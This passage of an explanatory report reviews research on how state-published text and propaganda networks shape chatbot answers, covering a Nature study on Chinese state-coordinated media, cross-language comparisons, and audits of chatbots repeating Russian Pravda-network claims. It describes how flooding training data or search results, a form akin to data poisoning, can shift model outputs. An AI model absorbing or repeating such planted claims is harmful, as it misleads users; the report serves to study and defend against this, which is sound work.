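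A flood normally adds false text without deleting the true text, and correction worked better in that case. When the researchers added false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected models picked the right card 82.7% of the time. The amount of false text was also extreme, between a fifth and a third of the training text in the runs for which they report a share. A model that learned a rumour from a few hundred web pages might be easier to correct, but a developer would first have to know which rumour to correct.

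Giving the models accurate information with the question was simpler. The researchers added the police's distinction between charges and other legal action to prompts about the bushfires. None of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts then mentioned arson arrests, though three still gave the wrong number of people charged.

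## Comparisons of chatbot answers across languages

Only the company that makes a commercial chatbot can retrain it without certain text to see how its answers change. But governments that control their news media have for years published large amounts of text favourable to themselves in their own languages. If this text influences models, a chatbot should answer more favourably about such a government in that country's language than in English.

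Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this prediction in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They treated existing media systems as a natural experiment, comparing conditions that they did not create. Five of the paper's six studies concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

### Government scripts in a Chinese corpus

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sometimes gives newspapers a script to print. Members of the team had previously identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts, many of them in commercial newspapers. For the first study, the team added 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They call the two collections "state-coordinated media".

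The researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. To choose the cut-off, they had two assistants read pairs of documents. One assistant judged that 86% of the pairs just above the cut-off involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

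About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched about as often as the corpus as a whole.

Most of the matching documents share passages with a state-coordinated article, often in standard official wording, rather than reprinting it. Many combine several unrelated items. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

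Counting by outlet, as Li and colleagues did, would therefore miss most of this text. Deduplication had also failed to remove the text, probably because it was only part of each page.

The paper reports that matches with the state-coordinated text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but this compares text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to one, which is the fairer figure.

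### Completing official phrases

The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. The researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words most distinctive of that media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters needed changing to match.

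Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Each model completed them at least as often as it completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus, some of which were legal notices that appear on many Chinese websites. Even low rates are informative, because models memorise little of their training text word for word.

Stock phrases about "Xi Jinping Thought" appear on so many Chinese pages that a model could learn them without training on any scripted articles. So the researchers also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that their training data included the scripted articles.

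### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar subjects and from the same years
- ordinary Chinese web pages, without those that matched state-coordinated media

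They then post-trained every version on the same instructions, nearly all in English, and asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a copy of Llama 2 given only the post-training. If 50% of the answers were judged more favourable, that would mean no change.

The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country", while the one trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

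The difference between scripted and unscripted state news is the most useful result because both sets covered similar subjects. It suggests that the scripts' slant had an effect beyond that of more exposure to Chinese political news. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

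The experiment with 6,400 articles shows that scripted news can shift a model, but not that the same number would shift a commercial one. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that commercial models train on a broad mixture that includes neutral and critical text, whereas this model's additional training was almost entirely propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and they note that text used late in training probably has more influence than earlier text.

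### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, the effect should be stronger when users write in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine assistants who knew Chinese politics then chose the more favourable answer in each pair, without knowing which language each answer was originally in.

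For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The 52.8% is an average, and the assistants clearly leaned towards the Chinese answer on some of these questions and towards the English answer on others.

The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of questions and more models. The results for China were as follows.

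| Model | Pairs in which the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The pattern was stronger in each company's larger model. In Chinese, several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which could explain the difference.

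These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. A model that added a positive adjective to every Chinese answer could score as high as one that denied a massacre in Chinese but described it in English.

The questions in the fourth study were also rather blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. The fifth study used 822 real prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

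The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a question or request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those they examined asked for new text, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. An essay written by a chatbot can spread the chatbot's slant to readers who never used it. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical.

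### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern in other countries. It covered those that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that each country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

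In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam, answers tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models gave about equally favourable answers in both languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets publish more negative stories because readers want them.

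The pattern held with several other measures of media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

The researchers also tested whether some languages produce more positive answers about everything, by asking about the United States in the same 37 languages. Press freedom generally did not predict how favourable those answers were, so the models' favourable tone was mostly specific to the speakers' own country. However, some languages from less free countries also produced more favourable answers about China.

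### Combining the six studies

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of these six results is proof on its own, but they argue that influence from state media best explains all of them together. The table lists the main weakness of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|
| State-coordinated text in CulturaX | Commercial developers may use different text or filter it more strictly |
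| Phrases completed by commercial models | Training on a phrase need not change a model's opinions |
| Additional training of Llama 2 | The model was small, and the added text was far more one-sided than a real corpus |
| Chinese and English answers to the researchers' questions | Chinese text may favour China for reasons unrelated to state media |
| Chinese and English answers to real prompts | The same alternative applies, and the users may not be typical |
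| Answers about 37 countries | Countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways |

Each study partly makes up for what the others leave untested. The training experiment shows that training on the text can change a model's answers, and the completion test suggests that commercial models were trained on it. The comparisons between languages show the predicted difference in finished chatbots, which have been through post-training.

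Web search is also unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers mostly queried fixed versions of the models, which normally answer without searching. The evidence therefore concerns what the models learned in training.

No commercial model trained without state-coordinated media is yet available for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the 75.3% comes from such text and how much from other differences between Chinese and English. In Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, the researchers call on developers to disclose more about their training data.

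### Rival explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what the government publishes. This alternative explanation is the hardest to exclude. Training Llama 2 on ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable to China, even after researchers removed pages that matched state-coordinated media. Some of the remaining pages may still reflect state influence that the matching missed, but some of the shift probably comes from ordinary writers.

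The Chinese government deletes criticism as well as publishing praise, and both change the balance of the text that remains. The comparisons between languages measure the combined effect, and only the training experiment isolates the effect of adding text. The comparisons therefore probably overstate what an operator could achieve by flooding alone, since a company or a foreign government that publishes many articles usually can't remove the ones that contradict them.

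English is not a neutral standard either. The blog flyingpenguin objects that the paper's criteria for state influence also fit American narratives in English-language sources. The researchers repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish in place of English and found the same pattern, so the result does not depend on English alone. Still, the comparisons show only how much a model's answers differ between languages, not which answer is closer to the truth.

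Developers' choices could also contribute. A company that does most of its post-training in English may correct slanted answers more thoroughly in English, whereas its general political outlook can't easily explain why the same model answers differently in two languages. When the researchers translated Llama 2's post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted articles had a weaker effect, which suggests that the language of post-training matters. In reply to a referee, they cited research in which post-training against toxic language in one language carried over to others. The two findings are compatible if the correction carries over only partly.

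Answers can also depend much more on who developed the model than on the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company that the Chinese government regulates, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o for 99% of the questions, in both languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found differences between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, as well as between languages, on 1,200 questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English.

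Using language models as judges is less of a problem. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o's verdicts gave 72.6%, close to the assistants' 75.3%, although the questions differed somewhat. Correcting the results with a sample of human verdicts changed them little. GPT-4o and Claude Opus also reached similar results when they judged the Claude models' answers in the 37-country study. However, the human verdicts covered only Chinese and English. In the 37-country study, the pattern for the Claude models was somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of English, so translation may have affected the result.

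The same referee considered the findings unsurprising, since models are known to reflect their training data, and listed three earlier studies that had found political differences between models' answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues replied that their contribution was to measure the influence of propaganda and connect it to training data. They also argued that the outcome was not obvious, because models share much of their knowledge across languages and developers post-train them extensively.

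### Results with newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. According to the site's *Model Audit* page, every commercial model tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

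The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89 across 38 countries. This is a very close inverse relationship, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are.

The method also changed. *Cross-National Audit* includes China as a 38th country, added as a reference point using data from the researchers' separate Chinese–English comparison. China has very little press freedom and a strong language effect, so including it probably raises the correlation a little. The replication leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original study kept them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the models' results are based on different sets of questions. On the other hand, a panel of six models judged most of the answers, which makes the result less dependent on any single judge.

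Newer models also complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. *Memorization Evidence* links this to their size, since larger models generally memorise more, but changes in the test may account for part of the increase. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed answers up to four times as long. They also searched the whole answer for the best match, instead of only its beginning. They rescored the older models' answers in the same way, but a longer answer offers more chances for a match. These changes matter less when comparing two kinds of phrase within one model, and the newer models still completed state-coordinated phrases at least as often as general web text.

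### Volume, wording and language

Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution will influence models most when it publishes a large amount of a particular kind of content, words its main ideas very consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The six studies do not test these conditions separately.

A smaller study of childhood vaccination gives some evidence for the third condition. Only health ministries have the authority to set official schedules, and they publish them in consistent wording. The researchers used the languages of 59 countries to ask three models at what age a child should receive particular doses. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own age in an estimated 8% of cases if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and in almost 17% if 98% did.

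Even the higher figure is low. For doses on which the two schedules differed, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time, although the researchers asked in the local language. Source-frequency bias would predict this if far more text repeats the American schedule. Models can therefore give a more common answer from another language even when an institution's answer dominates the text in its own. Answers to political questions about a particular country may be easier to influence, because less foreign text addresses them.

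Repeated phrases are easier for a model to memorise, but in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, varied documents planted beliefs more effectively than paraphrases did. Consistent claims in varied wording might therefore change a model's opinions more than the fixed phrases in official Chinese texts. The experiment with Llama 2 does not show whether this is true, because the scripted and unscripted articles differed in political slant as well as in wording.

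By these criteria, the Pravda network should have little influence in English, where it competes with an enormous amount of other text. It has a better chance in small languages, but there it still competes with local media it does not control. A government that controls its country's press does not face this competition at home.

### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional. The scripted articles they studied begin in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT's release, and the scripts were meant for Chinese newspaper readers. The articles reached training data because they were plentiful, free to read and widely copied. The mechanism resembles data poisoning, except that data poisoning is deliberate.

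Most of this text sits on ordinary websites whose owners copied official wording for their own reasons, so a developer would miss it by searching for coordinated fake sites or blocking state media outlets. To remove it, the developer would have to filter for the wording itself, which would also remove independent reporting that quotes it.

The same process could favour companies, religious organisations and interest groups that publish enough free text, though the researchers consider states the most powerful case. They worry that governments will now see a reason to publish more such text deliberately. Readers of a state newspaper can see who published an article, but a chatbot may repeat the same view without naming a source.

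## Audits of chatbots for Russian propaganda

The comparisons between languages mostly used fixed versions of models that answered without searching the web. Audits for Russian propaganda usually test chatbots as people use them, and most of these chatbots search the web as they answer. An auditor takes false claims that Russian outlets have spread, asks several chatbots about them and counts the bad answers. Published failure rates range from 5% to 71%, mainly because the auditors chose different questions and defined failure differently.

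### Five audits of false claims

In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They asked about each claim as a neutral user, as a user who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published the results that October.

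The Global Disinformation Index found the highest rates of repetition. In 2026, it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote but mainstream outlets have hardly covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

Greene and Shapiro ran by far the largest audit, reported in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. According to their own summary, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, even when the question was about one.

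The US broadcaster NPR also worked with NewsGuard on a test, published as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026 they asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
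|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 45, on 15 claims | 450 | Repeats the claim outright or with only a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 | 416 | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| NPR | 6 | 30, on 15 claims | 180 | Anything short of a full rebuttal | About 25% |
| GDI | 2 | On topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeats the claim, even while disputing it | 70% and 71% |
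| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | 6,000 | Nearly 90,000 | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### The choice of questions

GDI chose hard cases to test an automated way of finding state propaganda in answers about data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported the capture, but mainstream outlets hadn't because, according to GDI, it didn't happen. Anyone searching for it would therefore find mostly the Russian version. GDI's rates describe topics like this one and can't be applied to questions about the war in general.

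Greene and Shapiro asked both ordinary questions about Ukraine and questions about propaganda themes, and found even less agreement with the Kremlin on the ordinary ones. They criticize earlier audits for being too small and for choosing questions by opaque methods. The choice of questions better explains the high rates in those audits, though Greene and Shapiro mainly blame the small size. A small sample makes a rate less certain but doesn't push it upwards, and Alyukov and colleagues got the lowest rate of all with only 13 questions.

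Small samples are still a problem, because repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. NewsGuard's 450 answers concern only 15 claims. GDI asked about Volnoye eight times. If GDI repeated its other questions as often, the 128 answers from each model came from 16 questions, and replacing a few of them could have changed the result considerably.

The wording of a question matters too. When NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social media platform, which had never been available in Ukraine. In NPR's test, by contrast, every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots may have improved in the 16 months between the two tests, but the rise in debunking from 48% to about 75% doesn't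 establish this, because NPR tested fewer chatbots and left out the prompts designed to produce misinformation.

The choice of questions explains only part of the gap between NewsGuard's 33.6% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Five of their 13 questions were adapted from NewsGuard's, and these produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the rate for the adapted questions would have been only 13%.

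Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of chatbots and NewsGuard's stricter scoring. It may also come from timing, because NewsGuard had published its findings almost seven weeks earlier, which gave companies time to correct the answers it had criticised. Companies do react to such reports. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. An audit that reuses published questions may therefore make a chatbot look better than it is.

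Google also objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and didn't represent normal use. The same objection applies to the other audits, since none of them weights its questions by how often people ask them. Alyukov and colleagues think users rarely encounter this kind of disinformation under normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. They suggest that companies publish aggregated data on what people ask so that researchers can check this.

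### Repeating a claim while disputing it

When GDI asked Claude about Volnoye, Claude answered that Russia's Ministry of Defence had announced the village's capture. It added that it could find reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation. GDI counted such an answer as repeating the claim, but recorded separately that the model had flagged it. Under NewsGuard's rules, the same answer could count as misinformation, which includes answers that repeat a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues would probably have counted it as not supporting the claim.

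GDI's detailed figures show how much this matters. The following table converts them to approximate shares of all 128 answers from each model.

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

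GDI's headline rates for the two models are almost identical, at 71% for Mistral and 70% for the other. If only answers that presented a claim as true are counted, the rates fall to 34% for Mistral and 20% for the other model. These are still high, as one would expect on topics selected for their lack of reliable coverage.

Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeat a false claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The criticism is only partly fair, because according to its published method, NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it classified the claim as misinformation, but not if it gave only a vague warning. NewsGuard doesn't report how many of its 151 failures contained a vague warning, so readers can't recalculate its rate under a more lenient rule.

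Audits have good reason not to give full credit for every caveat. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR classed partly right answers as "muddled" and counted them as failures. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a warning is better than none but may not help readers who have to scroll through repeated disinformation to reach it.

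Changes in how often chatbots decline to answer also make their misinformation rates harder to compare over time. In March 2025, the chatbots gave no useful answer to 18% of NewsGuard's prompts. That September, Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covered a NewsGuard follow-up in which they answered every prompt. A chatbot that answers more prompts has more chances to be right or wrong, so its misinformation rate can rise even if it has become no more susceptible to propaganda.

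A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye included a denial, a warning, a neutral report and a statement that the claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same question disagreed about 3–4% of the time for three of their chatbots and 17% for Gemini. NewsGuard counted 450 answers, only enough for one from each chatbot to each prompt, so chance probably affected its results for individual claims.

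Counting false claims also misses subtler influence, because a model could reject every false claim in an audit and still describe events in one side's vocabulary. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) compared how models describe the war in Ukraine, including the place names they use, and found stable leanings that tests of factual accuracy did not pick up. In an answer to GDI, Mistral referred to a village in the "Dnepropetrovsk region", using the Russian form of a name that Ukrainians write as Dnipropetrovsk.

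### Citing a source without endorsing it

Some auditors count the sources that chatbots cite instead of judging the answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, chose this measure because there is no universal standard for bias, whereas anyone can check a link (FDD, 2026). Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found that almost a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Biased questions produced more such citations than neutral ones.

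A link to a propaganda site is a poor sign that a chatbot's answer endorses the site's claims. Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network in 34 answers (8%), but only four used the links to support a false claim. Two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. The rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which may give the site more credibility than it deserves. Only one answer explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

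Nearly all of the 34 links came from Copilot, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so which chatbot did worst depends on whether links or false answers are counted. Greene and Shapiro also found that the best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective when presenting it, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

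In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to false Pravda stories, and some of those answers debunked the stories. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore had no such link. Some came from the two chatbots that don't cite sources. Others may have drawn on the Russian state media and Telegram channels that Pravda copies, or accepted the premise of a misleading question. The audit is evidence that chatbots repeated claims found on Pravda sites, but it doesn't establish that they took most of those claims from the sites.

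*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined the sources cited in 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The three researchers work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited research body. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These citation rates are easy to confuse with NewsGuard's figure.

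The answers were still generally factual, so the 34.6% measures something different from NewsGuard's 33.6%. The chatbots rarely told readers that these sources were state-affiliated, so a Russian-speaking voter could get an accurate answer and still follow a link to a state outlet without warning. The rate varied considerably between the four assistants.

The differences between languages suggest that audits in English miss much of this exposure. Alyukov and colleagues tested only in English, as did NPR. Answers in Russian about Sweden's 2026 election cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, so the problem isn't confined to Latvia. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute Latvia's higher rate to its Russian-language media environment, which Russia has long tried to influence.

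Citations can also be missing or misleading. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. A study from Washington University in St. Louis, reported by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the hardest questions may have had few better sources.

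NPR also compared chatbots with search engines by checking the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex for the same 30 questions. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false claim uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the claim at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Chatbots cited state-linked sites about as often as the search engines listed them.

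### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network had "infected" Western chatbots. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), writing for the American Sunlight Project, warned that even the latest reasoning models were vulnerable to LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues dispute this, arguing that chatbots cite Pravda when credible outlets have left a gap in coverage, and that calling this successful manipulation exaggerates Russia's power.

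The study tested the two explanations by comparing three kinds of question. Three questions were about well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
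| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The chatbots linked to Pravda only where better sources were scarce, as the data-void explanation predicts. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of questions.

But a successful flood could produce the same pattern, because extra documents have the most effect where few others cover the topic. The lack of links on famous topics suggests that the flood failed there, but it doesn't explain the links on obscure ones. If a false story exists only on Pravda sites and a chatbot repeats it, the network has changed the answer by publishing it. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because disinformation thrives on obscure topics until they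 attract attention.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda doesn't seem to target data voids. It copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign designed to exploit gaps would concentrate on them. This is a fair argument about intent, but it matters less for the effect, because a network that republishes everything will fill many gaps without targeting them.

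The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than their labels suggest, because "data void" describes the conditions under which planted text works and "grooming" describes why someone planted it. The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues supports their claim that the effect they measured was small. Only 20 of 160 answers linked to Pravda, even on questions written to match its stories, and most answers with links did not endorse the claim. NewsGuard's evidence doesn't support its claim that all 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 are "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, and *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* promotes the company's own data as a safeguard for AI models.

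The Latvian study fits neither explanation well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there was no void to fill. Yet Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations also did not rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The lack of a rise makes a campaign timed for the vote unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of volume, because Russian state outlets have published large amounts in Russian for years, and a search in that language will find much of it.

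### Separating training from search

A chatbot with web search may give a false answer because the model learned the claim in training, because the search returned a false page, or because the model made something up in response to a misleading question. A model that learned a false claim may also answer correctly after reading a fact-check. A chatbot's failure rate, high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether a flood of text has changed the model.

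The date of a claim is often the best clue to whether a chatbot found it by searching or learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit told users that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit two weeks later, on 6 March. No developer could realistically have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. The same reasoning applies to Mistral's answers about Volnoye, which refer to the situation "as of August 2026", because Russia announced the village's capture only on 19 July 2026.

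Quick corrections also suggest that some chatbot answers come from live web search rather than training. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact regularly asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. In some cases, chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact's new articles. Retraining takes longer and doesn't provide links to sources. Other chatbots kept giving the wrong answer, and the cause of those errors is harder to identify.

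Chatbots may have learned older claims, such as the story about secret US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, during training. But DFRLab found that the English-language Pravda site had only 37 articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, so the chatbots that NewsGuard tested four months later probably learned little from that site through that archive. They could have learned the same claims from Russian state media or other websites.

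Sadeghi and Blachez describe an attack on "retrieved data", but they also write that grooming works by saturating training data with tokens from disinformation. Their audit didn't measure the two routes separately. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, which were connected to search engines, so their low rate doesn't isolate the effect of training data either. They did have reason to doubt that the chatbots were simply inventing answers, since several chatbots supported the same false claims and no answer contained a made-up web address.

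Auditors could establish a baseline by also asking chatbots about invented claims that nobody had published. If chatbots accepted the premise of these questions 10% of the time, for instance, auditors could not attribute the first 10 percentage points of a failure rate to propaganda.

### Audits with search switched off

Testing models without web search rules out search results as a cause of their answers. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, tested 60 models in 2026. The models had to answer without help from the web, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The institute asked 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian narratives, with neutral, biased and manipulative wording, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* It scored each answer from 1 to 5,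 where 1 meant that the model repeated Russian talking points.

Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Nemotron 3 from Nvidia and Qwen 3.6 Plus from Alibaba came next. Mistral's models finished in the bottom third, even the recent Medium 3.5. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, scored the answers. This could have biased the scores in favour of Claude models, although disinformation experts from the organisation Propastop checked them.

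Mistral also did worse than Claude in GDI's test, where both models could search. Together, the two results suggest that some of the difference comes from the models and not just from the pages they find. A model can learn to treat a ministry's claim about a village as doubtful even if that claim was not in its training data. This could explain why Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral in GDI's test but presented fewer claims as true.

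A poor score without search still doesn't show which part of training caused it. A model may repeat a Russian narrative because it was trained on a lot of Russian text, or because its developer trained it to present both sides of every dispute. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a search tool, including some adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. When asked in Russian about Russian disinformation, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted it least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly, which should discourage simple guesses about the cause.

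Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the composition of the training corpus, its coverage of each language and the format of the prompt mattered more than which country a model was meant to serve. Adapting a model with mostly Ukrainian text may leave its behaviour in Russian largely unchanged. The study covered few models, though, so the result could also reflect other differences in how they were trained.

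There is evidence that fact-checks, as well as propaganda, affect models through training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. Even one published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found a large benefit when fact-checks enter a model's training data. This would be encouraging for defenders, since publishing one article takes far less work than flooding the web. However, fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already attracted attention, so other reporting on the same claims may explain some of the apparent benefit.

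The clearest test would be to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and to compare claims from before and after its training data ends. If the model repeated an old claim without search but not a new one of the same kind, it probably learned the old claim in training. Even then, an outside auditor would not know whether the developer's post-training had weakened or strengthened the effect. Finding out would require the base model, which the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots do not release.

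## Experiments and cases with pages planted for AI search

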